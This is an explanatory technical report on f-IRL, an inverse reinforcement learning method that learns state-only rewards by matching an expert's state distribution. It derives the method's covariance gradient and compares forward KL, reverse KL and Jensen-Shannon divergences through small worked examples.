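# Learning state-only rewards by matching state distributions: f-IRL and related methods

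## Learning a reward from the states an expert visits

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour, so that an agent can then train on that reward. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, also called f-IRL. The method requires data on which states an expert visits and how often, but not on the actions the expert took. From this data it learns a reward that depends only on the state, along with an agent that visits states in roughly the same proportions as the expert.

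The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent is in a state, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, and takes an action, such as applying a torque. The dynamics give the probability of the next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for T steps produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory.

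Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for a policy with a high expected return. Writing down the reward can be the hard part. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a robot that inserts a peg using camera images, a simple task with a complicated reward function.

### Imitation with and without actions

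Imitation learning replaces a hand-written reward with an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state. This requires no interaction with the environment, but one wrong action can take the agent to a state that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy is more likely to choose another wrong action.

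Inverse reinforcement learning first infers the expert's reward, then trains a policy on it. This takes more work than learning a policy directly. The attraction, according to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019), is that a reward is the most concise and portable representation of a task. If the robot changes, its old policy may be useless, but the reward still describes what it should achieve.

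An expert's behaviour does not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Gleave and Toyer note that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best. But two rewards can also agree in every state the expert visited and differ in states it never reached, and nobody would notice the difference until an agent had reason to go there.

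Basic behaviour cloning also needs the expert's actions, which are often unavailable. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for this situation. A person can teach a robot by moving its arm while it records joint angles and torques, but such sessions are hard to arrange and sometimes impossible, and videos do not record torques. Even when actions are recorded, the learner may not be able to use them. A robot with a low speed limit cannot follow a faster robot's commands, and even two robots of the same make can differ in battery charge, wear, load or floor friction. Learning from states avoids the need to copy commands, provided the two robots' states are comparable.

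### The state marginal

f-IRL reduces the expert's behaviour to a single distribution. The state marginal of a policy is the share of time steps that the agent spends in each state, averaged over trajectories. Write η_τ(s) for the number of times that trajectory τ visits state s. Then

ρ(s) = E[η_τ(s)] / T,

where the expectation is over the trajectories that the policy produces. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, define it in this way for episodes of fixed length. The f-IRL derivation leaves the starting state out of the count, because no policy can change it.

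All the worked numbers use one small example. At the start of each run, an agent chooses between two routes, each two time steps long. The first route visits A twice, and the second visits B and then C. An expert takes the first route in three runs out of four. Four typical runs therefore contain eight time steps, with six in A, one in B and one in C, so the expert's state marginal ρ_E is 3/4 for A and 1/8 each for B and C. A learner that picks its route by tossing a coin has a marginal of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

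When states are continuous, as they are for most robots, ρ(s) is a density rather than a list of shares, but the idea is the same.

It is easy to construct two different policies with the same state marginal. For example, if the state records only position, an agent that circles a track clockwise can have the same marginal as one that circles it anticlockwise. For this reason, Ghasemipour and colleagues do not call state-marginal matching imitation learning. How much this matters depends on what the state includes. If it also included velocity, the two agents would have different marginals.

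There is some evidence, though, that the distribution of states contains much of the information needed for imitation. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's choice of action in the states the expert visited, with a method that also matches how often the expert is in each state. With four demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", cloning scored 82 and the matching method 6,607. With 32 demonstrations, the scores were 147 and 6,365. These are averages of only three training runs, but the gap is very large, and the type of divergence cannot explain it because both methods minimise the same one. However, the matching method also used the expert's actions, and it was trained by interacting with the simulator while cloning was not, so the result does not show that states alone are enough.

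### Soft-optimal policies

Learning a reward from ρ_E requires a rule that maps any candidate reward to behaviour. Plain optimality is a poor rule because, in the two-route example, no reward singles out the expert's three-to-one split. An optimal agent always takes the route with the higher return, and if the returns are equal, every mixture of the two routes is equally good.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning fixes this by paying the agent for randomness. The agent maximises

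E[ Σ_t ( r(s_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state s_t, a measure of how unpredictable that choice is. The temperature α sets the price of predictability. The policy that maximises this sum is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r. A high temperature pushes it towards random choice, and a temperature near zero brings back ordinary optimality.

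Under deterministic dynamics the soft-optimal policy produces trajectories with probability

ρ_θ(τ) = (1/Z) p(τ) exp( Σ_t r_θ(s_t) / α ).

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward, such as the weights of a neural network. The factor p(τ) is the probability that the dynamics contribute, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Routes with equal return are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its return.

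In the example, suppose that α = 1, B and C have a reward of 0, and A has a reward of 0.549, which is half of log 3 (all logarithms here are natural). The first route then has a return of log 3 and the second a return of 0, so the agent chooses between them with odds of 3 to 1, as the expert does. With the same reward and α = 10, the agent takes the first route only 53% of the time. With α = 0.1, it visits B and C about once in 59,000 runs. The values of a learned reward therefore mean little without the temperature α.

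When the dynamics are random, the formula gives extra probability to trajectories with a high return even when that return is due to luck, which a real agent cannot control. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered the formula only as an approximation for random dynamics, assuming that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that when this assumption fails, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories biases the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The derivation of f-IRL starts from this formula, so it is exact for deterministic dynamics and approximate for random ones.

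### The objective and three divergences

Each reward now leads to one soft-optimal policy, and each policy to one state marginal, ρ_θ. What remains is to measure how far ρ_θ is from ρ_E. f-IRL uses an f-divergence for this. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and two distributions P and Q. Then

D_f(P ‖ Q) = E_{s∼Q}[ f( P(s) / Q(s) ) ].

The divergence is the average of f(P/Q) over states drawn from Q, where P/Q is the ratio of the two distributions at each state. This ratio averages to 1 under Q if Q covers every state that P does. Because f is convex, the divergence is then at least f(1), which is zero. If P and Q are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero.

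In f-IRL the expert always takes the place of P and the learner the place of Q. The ratio is the density ratio, u(s) = ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s), which says how much more often the expert visits a state than the learner does. For the coin-tossing learner u is 1.5 at A and 0.5 at B and C. The objective is

L_f(θ) = D_f(ρ_E ‖ ρ_θ),

and learning means adjusting θ to make it small. Three choices of f matter for what follows. The last column gives the divergence between the expert and the coin-tossing learner.

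| Divergence | f(u) | What it equals | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | KL(expert ‖ learner) | 0.131 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | KL(learner ‖ expert) | 0.144 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (1+u) log((1+u)/2) | KL(expert ‖ average) + KL(learner ‖ average) | 0.068 |

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = E_{s∼P}[log(P(s)/Q(s))], and "average" is the equal mixture of the expert's and learner's state distributions. The Jensen-Shannon generator gives twice the standard Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doubles the gradient but doesn't move the minimum.

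The order of the arguments often causes confusion. Ghasemipour and colleagues put the expert first in their derivation but the learner first in their summary of methods. With a fixed f, swapping the two turns forward KL into reverse KL. In this report, "forward" means KL(expert ‖ learner), which heavily penalises a learner for missing states that the expert visits. "Reverse" means KL(learner ‖ expert), which heavily penalises a learner for visiting states that the expert avoids.

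In the example, all three divergences fall to zero when the learner takes the first route three times in four. A target is attainable if some soft-optimal policy for a state-only reward can match it exactly, and in that case the choice of f does not change which marginal is best. Some targets are not attainable. For instance, every route in the example that includes B or C includes both, so no policy can spend half its time in B and none in C.

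Unattainable targets are a practical concern because ρ_E need not come from an expert. f-IRL accepts either a sample of states from demonstrations or a density written by hand. Ni and colleagues suggest a density that excludes unsafe states, a uniform density for an agent that should explore, and a bell curve centred on a goal for an agent that should reach it. Specifying where an agent should spend its time may well be easier than tuning a penalty until the agent behaves, but the dynamics may not allow a hand-written density.

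### Where the method came from

The oldest part of these methods is the maximum-entropy model of behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues used it to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces, recorded by 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. Each road segment was a state, and the return of a route was the sum of its segments' rewards. On held-out test trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Their method fits the probability of whole demonstrated routes and does not compare state marginals directly.

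Lee and colleagues proposed state marginal matching to train agents that explore well before they have any particular task. The method trains a policy until its state marginal matches a target, which is uniform by default, by minimising what this report calls the reverse KL. The agent trains on log p\*(s) − log ρ_π(s), where p\* is the target and ρ_π is the agent's own marginal. This rewards states that the agent visits less often than the target requires, and it changes whenever the policy does.

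Also in 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues published f-MAX, which extends matching to a broad family of f-divergences and works from samples of the target distribution. In one demonstration, they steered a simulated arm using only lines and points that a short Python script drew in space. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues independently developed a similar general framework for joint distributions over states and actions in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019).

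Lee's method and f-MAX both produce a policy that matches the target, but neither produces a stationary reward, meaning a fixed reward from which a new agent can learn the expert's behaviour from scratch. Sikchi, Ni and colleagues aimed to supply one in *Learning Rewards via State Marginal Matching*, a short paper that already contains the f-IRL objective and a formula for its gradient with respect to the reward. Their version took a hand-written density as its main input, and they tested it on a point moving around a square room and on a two-jointed arm. The work began as a course project at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2020, advised by Lisa Lee and Benjamin Eysenbach, who had helped develop state marginal matching. The same six authors developed it into f-IRL, adding learning from expert samples and tests on harder simulated robots, and Ni and colleagues presented the result at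 the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2020.

The reward's usefulness depends first on whether it still produces the right behaviour when the dynamics change. The two-route example suggests that it may not. With α = 1, a reward of 0.549 at A and zero elsewhere reproduces the expert's marginal, and so does a reward of −1.099 at B and zero elsewhere. If the dynamics change so that the second route visits C twice and skips B, the first reward still sends the agent to A three times in four, but the second leaves it indifferent between the routes. The other question is how the choice between forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon affects the learner's final behaviour and the reward it learns.

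## The gradient of the divergence with respect to the reward

f-IRL lowers the divergence by gradient descent, which requires computing how L_f changes when the reward changes slightly. The reward affects L_f only through the soft-optimal policy. Finding that policy can take a long run of reinforcement learning, and differentiating through every step of that run would require a great deal of computation. The main theorem of *f-IRL* makes this differentiation unnecessary. Because the exponential formula for trajectories gives each one's probability as a function of the reward, the gradient has a closed form, which is a covariance between two sums along the learner's own trajectories.

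### How the state marginal responds to the reward

The derivation is easiest to follow for a tabular reward, which has a separate adjustable number r(s) for each state. The return of a trajectory τ is then Σ_s η_τ(s) r(s), where η_τ(s) again counts the visits to s after the starting state. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula for deterministic dynamics gives

log ρ_θ(τ) = log p(τ) + (1/α) Σ_s η_τ(s) r(s) − log Z.

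Now change the reward of a single state x. The term log p(τ) stays the same, because it depends only on the dynamics. The return term changes at the rate η_τ(x)/α. The normaliser Z is the sum of p(τ) exp(Σ_t r(s_t)/α) over all trajectories, and the derivative of its logarithm is the learner's average number of visits to x, divided by α. Putting these together,

∂ log ρ_θ(τ) / ∂r(x) = ( η_τ(x) − E[η(x)] ) / α.

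A trajectory becomes more likely if it visits x more often than the learner does on average, and less likely if it visits x less often.

The state marginal is ρ_θ(s) = E[η(s)]/T. When the reward at x changes, the visit counts of each trajectory stay fixed and only the probabilities of the trajectories move. Multiplying each trajectory's visits to s by the change in its probability, and adding up, gives

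∂ρ_θ(s) / ∂r(x) = (1/(αT)) ( E[η(s) η(x)] − E[η(s)] E[η(x)] ) = Cov( η(s), η(x) ) / (αT).

*f-IRL* derives the same expression by applying the quotient rule to the marginal. By this expression, a higher reward at x increases the learner's time in s if trajectories that visit x often also tend to visit s often. When s = x, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so a higher reward at a state never reduces the time spent there.

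In the two-route example, the coin-tossing learner's visits to A, B and C are either (2, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1), with equal probability. With α = 1 and T = 2, the formula gives these rates of change:

| Reward that increases | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(A) | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| r(B) | −0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| r(C) | −0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

Each row adds up to zero, because the shares always add up to one. A higher reward at B increases the share of C exactly as much as the share of B, since the agent cannot visit one without the other.

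### From the marginal to the divergence

For a finite set of states, the objective is

L_f = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) f( ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s) ).

The learner's marginal appears twice in each term, as a weight and inside the density ratio u. By the product rule, the derivative of the term for s with respect to ρ_θ(s) is

f(u) + ρ_θ · f′(u) · ( −ρ_E / ρ_θ² ) = f(u) − u f′(u).

*f-IRL* calls this function h_f(u). Its value at a state s, h_f(u(s)), is the rate at which the divergence rises as the learner spends more time in s. More time in one state means less time in others, so only differences in this value between states matter.

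The chain rule now combines the price of each state with the response of the marginal:

∂L_f / ∂r(x) = (1/(αT)) Σ_s h_f(u(s)) Cov( η(s), η(x) ).

Covariance is linear, so the sum over states can move inside it. For any one trajectory, Σ_s h_f(u(s)) η_τ(s) is the sum of the prices of the states it visits, one for each time step. Hence

∂L_f / ∂r(x) = (1/(αT)) Cov( Σ_t h_f(u(s_t)), η(x) ).

A neural network has parameters θ that affect the rewards of many states at once. Each state's contribution then has to be multiplied by ∇_θ r_θ(x), the gradient of that state's reward, and the contributions added up. The sum of η_τ(x) ∇_θ r_θ(x) over states is the sum of reward gradients along the trajectory, which leads to the theorem:

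∇_θ L_f(θ) = (1/(αT)) Cov( Σ_t h_f(u(s_t)), Σ_t ∇_θ r_θ(s_t) ).

The covariance is over the learner's trajectories. From a batch of these trajectories, a program can compute both sums for each one and then the covariance across the batch. Backpropagation gives the reward gradients. The gradient of the divergence depends on the expert only through the density ratio u, which the method has to estimate in practice.

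The temperature α affects the speed of learning by more than the factor 1/α in the gradient. Behaviour depends on r/α, so raising the temperature also reduces the effect of each reward change on the policy. With a fixed step size, raising α from 1 to 10 makes the change in r/α from each step a hundred times smaller.

### What h_f rewards and penalises

Working out f(u) − u f′(u) for the three divergences gives:

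| Divergence | f′(u) | h_f(u) | Slope of h_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | log u + 1 | −u | −1 |
| Reverse KL | −1/u | 1 − log u | −1/u |
| Jensen-Shannon | log( 2u/(1+u) ) | log 2 − log(1+u) | −1/(1+u) |

The list in *f-IRL* gives −log(1+u) for Jensen-Shannon, without the log 2. This doesn't change the gradient, because adding a constant to h_f adds T times that constant to every trajectory's sum, which leaves the covariance unchanged.

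The cancellation requires every trajectory to have the same length. If episodes can end early, as when a robot falls over, a constant in h_f adds more to long episodes than to short ones. Gleave and Toyer describe a related bias in other reward-learning methods, where a reward that is always positive can keep a robot upright regardless of what else it has learned. They recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing algorithms.

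All three slopes are negative, and this follows from convexity. Differentiating h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u) gives f′(u) − f′(u) − u f″(u), which leaves

h_f′(u) = −u f″(u).

Because a density ratio is never negative and a convex function has f″ ≥ 0, h_f never increases with the density ratio. Where f″ > 0, as it is for these three divergences, h_f strictly decreases. So h_f is lowest at the states that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and gradient descent raises the reward of trajectories that pass through many of them.

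For total variation distance, f(u) = |u − 1|/2, so h_f is 1/2 where u is below 1 and −1/2 where u is above 1. The gradient then depends on which states the learner visits too often, but not on the size of the excess.

*f-IRL* explains the gradient by saying that descent increases the reward of trajectories with a higher sum of density ratios. This is exact for forward KL, where h_f(u) = −u. For the other divergences, the gradient depends on the sum of h_f, which can differ between two trajectories with the same sum of ratios.

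### Targets that do not add up to one

It is often easier to write down a target density up to an unknown factor. A designer might specify that one region should get ten times as much of the agent's time as another, without working out the total over every reachable state. Suppose the designer supplies c ρ_E(s) instead of ρ_E(s), where the constant c is unknown. Under reverse KL, h_f becomes

1 − log(c u) = 1 − log u − log c.

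With reverse KL, the extra term is a constant, so the covariance removes it and the gradient stays the same. With forward KL, −u becomes −cu, which multiplies the gradient by c without changing its direction, so the unknown factor only changes the step size. Forward KL therefore nearly shares what *f-IRL* presents as a special advantage of reverse KL.

Jensen-Shannon is more sensitive to the target's scale, because log(1 + cu) changes shape with c. If c is very small, log(1 + cu) is close to cu and the gradient points in almost the same direction as for forward KL. If c is very large, it is close to log c + log u and the gradient approaches that of reverse KL. A badly scaled target would therefore change which divergence the learner effectively minimises.

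With reverse KL, the gradient cannot be computed if a hand-written target is exactly zero in a state that the learner visits, because log u is then minus infinity. A target meant to exclude unsafe states therefore needs to give them a very small positive density.

### Gradients for a target the agent cannot match

The choice of divergence matters most when the target is unattainable. In the two-route example, suppose a designer asks for shares of 0.50 in A, 0.02 in B and 0.48 in C. No policy can produce these shares, because the shares of B and C are always equal.

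Start from zero reward, with α = 1 and T = 2. Both routes are equally likely, and the learner's marginal is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). The density ratios are

u(A) = 0.50/0.50 = 1, u(B) = 0.02/0.25 = 0.08, u(C) = 0.48/0.25 = 1.92.

The next step is to add up h_f along each route:

| Divergence | First route (A, A) | Second route (B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1 − 1 = −2 | −0.08 − 1.92 = −2 |
| Reverse KL | 2 − 2 log 1 = 2 | 2 − log 0.08 − log 1.92 = 3.873 |
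| Jensen-Shannon | −2 log 2 = −1.386 | −log 1.08 − log 2.92 = −1.149 |

With two equally likely outcomes, a covariance is one quarter of the product of the two differences. Under reverse KL, the sums of h_f differ by 2 − 3.873 = −1.873. The first route makes two more visits to A than the second, so the covariance for A is −1.873 × 2 / 4 = −0.937. Dividing by αT = 2 gives a gradient of −0.468. The first route makes one visit fewer to B, and one fewer to C, so the gradient for each of those states is half as large and has the opposite sign. The same steps give all nine entries:

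| Divergence | Gradient at A | Gradient at B | Gradient at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | −0.468 | +0.234 | +0.234 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.059 | +0.030 | +0.030 |

A direct calculation confirms the reverse KL entry for A. Raising r(A) from 0 to 0.01 lowers the reverse KL from 0.4684 to 0.4637, a slope of about −0.47.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so under reverse KL it raises the reward at A and lowers it at B and C, which makes the first route more likely. This happens because B's ratio of 0.08 gives it a weight of 3.53, compared with 1 for each visit to A, and C's low weight of 0.35 is not enough to offset that. The Jensen-Shannon gradient has the same direction but is about one eighth as large.

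With forward KL, the gradient is zero and the reward does not change. The gradient depends on the sum of the density ratios along each route, and the shortfall at B exactly cancels the excess at C because the learner's share of A is already right. Density ratios average to 1 over the learner's time steps, so their sum along a two-step route averages to 2. The first route's sum is exactly 2, so the second's must be too. The forward KL is still 0.263, so a zero gradient does not imply that the state distributions match.

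The three divergences agree much more closely when the target is attainable. If the target for the same learner is the expert's marginal of (3/4, 1/8, 1/8), the gradient at A is −0.5 under forward KL, −0.549 under reverse KL and −0.255 under Jensen-Shannon. All three move the learner towards the first route, and descent with small enough steps leads to the same marginal under each. When the target is unattainable, the marginal the learner reaches depends on how the divergence weighs one mismatch against another.

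### Where descent stops

With a tabular reward, descent stops exactly when every feasible trajectory has the same sum of h_f. Let H(τ) be this sum along a trajectory τ. The gradient at state x is then Cov(H, η(x))/(αT). If this is zero for every x, multiplying each covariance by h_f(u(x)) and adding them up shows that Cov(H, H), the variance of H, is also zero. A soft-optimal policy gives every feasible trajectory some probability, so H must be equal on all of them. Conversely, if H is equal on all feasible trajectories, its covariance with anything is zero, so the gradient is zero. If H differs between feasible trajectories, descent can still lower the divergence by moving probability from those with higher H to those with lower H.

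Whether this implies a match depends on the dynamics. Suppose that only constant functions of the state have the same sum along every feasible trajectory. Then h_f(u(s)) must be the same in every state when descent stops. If h_f is strictly decreasing, the ratio u(s) must also be the same in every state. Both marginals sum to one, so that ratio is 1 and every stationary point is an exact match.

An agent that can choose between A and B at each of two steps meets this condition. The trajectories A-A and A-B are both feasible, so a function with the same sum along every feasible trajectory must have the same value at A and B. The two-route example does not meet the condition, because the function that is 0 at A, +1 at B and −1 at C sums to zero along both routes. This is why forward KL could stop at a mismatch there.

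The condition does not guarantee that a stationary point exists. Suppose an agent must visit A first and can then either stay in A or move to B. The trajectories A-A and A-B satisfy the condition, but the agent can never spend more than half its time in B. If the target puts three quarters of the time in B, the gradient never reaches zero. Descent keeps raising the reward at B relative to A, and the learner's share of time in B approaches one half.

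A neural-network reward can also stop learning for reasons unrelated to the dynamics. The gradient with respect to its parameters is zero whenever no small change to them would reduce the divergence, even if changing the rewards of individual states would. In the extreme case, a reward with a single parameter that sets the same value for every state never learns anything.

The functions with equal sums also determine which reward the method learns. Adding one of them to the reward changes the return of every feasible trajectory by the same amount, so the soft-optimal policy stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that also covers random dynamics. It defines how sensitive the soft-optimal policy is to changes in the reward, and shows that this sensitivity is zero in exactly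 the directions that leave the distribution of trajectories unchanged. These directions depend on the dynamics but not on the current reward.

For a tabular reward, the f-IRL gradient has no component in these directions, so gradient descent never changes the reward along them. In the two-route example, every gradient is a multiple of (2, −1, −1). Starting from zero with the attainable target of (3/4, 1/8, 1/8), descent leads to a reward of 0.366 at A and −0.183 at B and C. This reward produces the correct odds of 3 to 1, but so does a reward of 0.549 at A and zero elsewhere. The method reaches the first reward because it starts from zero, and a different initial reward could lead to a different final one. Such differences may or may not matter under new dynamics.

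Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does not filter out these directions in the same way. Its gradient, as Gleave and Toyer derive it, is the difference between the expert's and the learner's summed reward gradients. For a tabular reward, this is the difference in visit counts. With the unattainable target, the expert's visits would be (1, 0.04, 0.96) and the learner's are (1, 0.5, 0.5), so the method would lower the reward at B and raise it at C at the same rate. Both routes would still have the same return, so behaviour would not change and the gap between the two rewards would grow indefinitely. This can happen with a hand-written density, but not when the target comes from complete demonstrations under the same deterministic dynamics, because their visits to B and C would be equal.

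### What changes when the dynamics are random

*f-IRL* describes its result as the exact gradient, but the exponential formula behind it is only approximate in stochastic environments. Gleave and Toyer prove that the formula matches the soft-optimal policy when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed.

A single decision shows what goes wrong otherwise. A safe action leads to a state with a reward of 0. A gamble leads with equal probability to a win with a reward of 1 or a loss with a reward of −100, values taken from a similar example by Gleave and Toyer. With α = 1, the exponential formula gives the safe outcome a weight of 1, the win a weight of ½e = 1.36, and the loss a weight of almost 0. Dividing by the total gives the win a probability of 58%. No agent can achieve this, because even one that always gambled would win only half the time. The actual soft-optimal policy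 almost never gambles, because the gamble has an expected reward of −49.5, compared with 0 for the safe action.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the optimism arises because the exponential formula comes from assuming that the agent did well and inferring what must have happened. This inference concerns only the agent's actions when the dynamics are deterministic, but when they are random it also makes lucky transitions look more likely, as if the agent could influence chance by accepting a penalty. In the gamble, the penalty for guaranteeing a win is log 2.

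The difference appears in how each approach values an action. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state, including the entropy bonus for later choices. With α = 1, the exponential formula values an action as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ],

whereas the soft-optimal policy uses

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ].

The two are identical if the next state is certain. Otherwise, a single very good outcome can dominate the average of exponentials, however bad the other outcomes are. Levine obtains the second rule by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy change.

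An earlier paper had arrived at the same rule by a different route. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, started from the fact that an agent cannot know the result of a random transition until after it has acted. They defined causal entropy as the sum of the entropies of the agent's choices, each conditioned only on the states and actions up to that point:

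Σ_t H( a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1} ).

This is the entropy that the soft-optimal objective rewards. The entropy of complete trajectories is larger because it also includes the randomness of the transitions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the difference "bonus entropy". In the example, with every reward at zero, an agent that maximised causal entropy would gamble half the time, while one that maximised the entropy of complete trajectories would gamble two times in three, because the gamble has two possible outcomes.

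Training the policy with the correct rule does not by itself repair the f-IRL gradient. At zero reward, the exponential formula and the soft-optimal policy happen to agree: the agent gambles half the time, and wins and losses each occur in a quarter of runs. But they disagree about what a slightly higher reward for winning would do:

| Rate of change when the reward for winning rises | Safe | Win | Loss |
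|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance formula | −0.125 | +0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| Soft-optimal policy | −0.125 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 |

A higher reward for winning makes the agent gamble more often, so it also loses more often. But the covariance formula predicts fewer losses, because wins and losses never occur in the same run.

Villin and colleagues give a general expression for this error. They split the covariance of a trajectory's features into two parts. For a tabular reward, the features are the visit counts, and the result is

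Cov(visits) = α × (sensitivity of expected visits to the reward) + (covariance due to chance).

The f-IRL gradient needs only the sensitivity. The part of the covariance due to chance comes from random transitions and random starting states, and it vanishes when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. A physics simulator without added noise has deterministic transitions, but if each episode begins from a slightly different pose, some of the variation in visits comes from that pose, which the agent cannot choose. With deterministic transitions, a program can correct for this by computing the covariance separately for each starting state and averaging the results, though this requires several trajectories from each state. Random transitions are harder to correct for, because the program would have to separate the effect of each choice from the chance events that followed.

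The error does not affect an exact match, because u is then 1 everywhere, so every trajectory has the same sum of h_f and the covariance is zero, whatever the dynamics. But it can matter when an exact match is impossible. Suppose the target for the gamble is 0.5 safe, 0.1 wins and 0.4 losses. At zero reward, the true gradient of the forward KL is zero, since gambling half the time is the best the agent can do. The covariance formula instead gives a gradient of +0.15 for the win and −0.15 for the loss. Descent would keep lowering the reward for winning and raising the reward for losing by equal amounts. The gamble's expected reward would stay at zero, so the agent would behave as before, but the learned reward would increasingly favour losing.

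## Estimating the gradient and training the reward

To use the covariance formula, a program needs a soft-optimal policy for the current reward, trajectories from that policy, and the density ratio at every state they visit. *f-IRL* obtains all three in a loop, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 1. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
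3. Estimate the density ratio u(s) at each visited state.
4. Compute the covariance across the trajectories.
5. Move the reward's parameters a small step against the gradient.

At the end, the program returns the final reward and the final policy.

For the first step, the experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for finding approximately soft-optimal policies when actions are continuous, such as joint torques. SAC trains a critic network to estimate the future reward and entropy bonus that follow an action. The policy is a second network, the actor, which outputs a bell curve over actions. Training shifts the curve towards actions with high critic estimates, while the entropy bonus keeps it from becoming too narrow. SAC stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them many times.

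The fourth step is short. For N trajectories, let H_i be the sum of h_f(u) along trajectory i, H̄ the average of these sums, and R_i the sum of the trajectory's rewards. The program computes

(1/(αTN)) Σ_i (H_i − H̄) R_i

and differentiates it with respect to θ, treating the trajectories and density ratios as fixed. Sikchi and colleagues call this a surrogate objective. Its value is not the divergence, but its gradient estimates the divergence's gradient.

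A small batch makes this estimate noisy even when the density ratios are exact. In the two-route example, the forward KL gradient at A is −0.5 for the coin-tossing learner. If seven runs in a batch of ten take the first route, the estimate is −0.42. If all ten take the same route, the estimate is zero and the reward doesn't change.

### The density ratio for a known target

When a designer specifies the target density ρ_E, only the learner's density ρ_θ is unknown. The program approximates it with a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump on each sampled state and averages the bumps.

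*f-IRL* tests this on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The policy takes eight numbers as input, including joint angles and velocities, but the target distribution covers only the fingertip's position in the plane. In each iteration, the program runs the policy for 1,000 trajectories of 30 steps and fits the estimate to the resulting 30,000 states, with a bandwidth (the radius of each bump) of 0.02. The fingertip can reach almost all of a disc of radius 0.21, so one bump covers about 0.9% of the disc. If the sampled positions were spread evenly over the disc, about 270 of them would contribute to the estimate at a typical point.

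The estimate is less reliable where the learner rarely goes. If a visited state has no neighbours within 0.02, its estimated density comes only from its own bump. One of the Reacher targets is a single bell curve, and at its peak such a state would have an estimated ratio of 1,200. The estimate is also less accurate at the edge of the disc. About half of a bump there lies outside the disc, where the fingertip can never be, so the estimated density can be half the true density, which doubles the estimated ratio.

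Estimating these densities takes far more data than training the policy. Over 800 iterations, SAC trains for 240,000 steps (10 episodes per iteration), while the density estimates use 24 million. The published Reacher plots end at about 250,000 steps, so they appear to count only the training episodes. Methods that estimate density ratios have traditionally needed fresh data from the current policy, which *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2020) identifies as a major source of inefficiency.

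Kernel estimates also become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. A kernel that spans a tenth of each coordinate's range covers 1% of a square but only one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional cube. For robots with many joints, f-IRL uses a classifier instead.

### The density ratio for expert samples

The classifier D(s) estimates the probability that a state came from the expert rather than the learner. It trains on states from both, and maximises

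E_{s∼ρ_E}[log D(s)] + E_{s∼ρ_θ}[log(1 − D(s))].

The contribution of a single state is ρ_E log D + ρ_θ log(1 − D), which is highest when D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_θ). Dividing D by 1 − D then gives the density ratio:

u(s) = D(s) / (1 − D(s)).

For the coin-tossing learner, the best classifier outputs 0.6 at A and 1/3 at B and C. The ratios are therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at A and (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 at B and C, the same as before.

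The formula becomes very sensitive when the classifier is nearly certain. This is common with few demonstrations, because a flexible network can memorise the 1,000 or so states in a single demonstration. The table shows h_f, which determines how strongly each state affects the gradient.

| D(s) | Ratio u | h_f, forward KL | h_f, reverse KL | h_f, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 10.21 | 0.693 |
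| 0.01 | 0.0101 | −0.0101 | 5.60 | 0.683 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −99 | −3.60 | −3.91 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | −9,999 | −8.21 | −8.52 |

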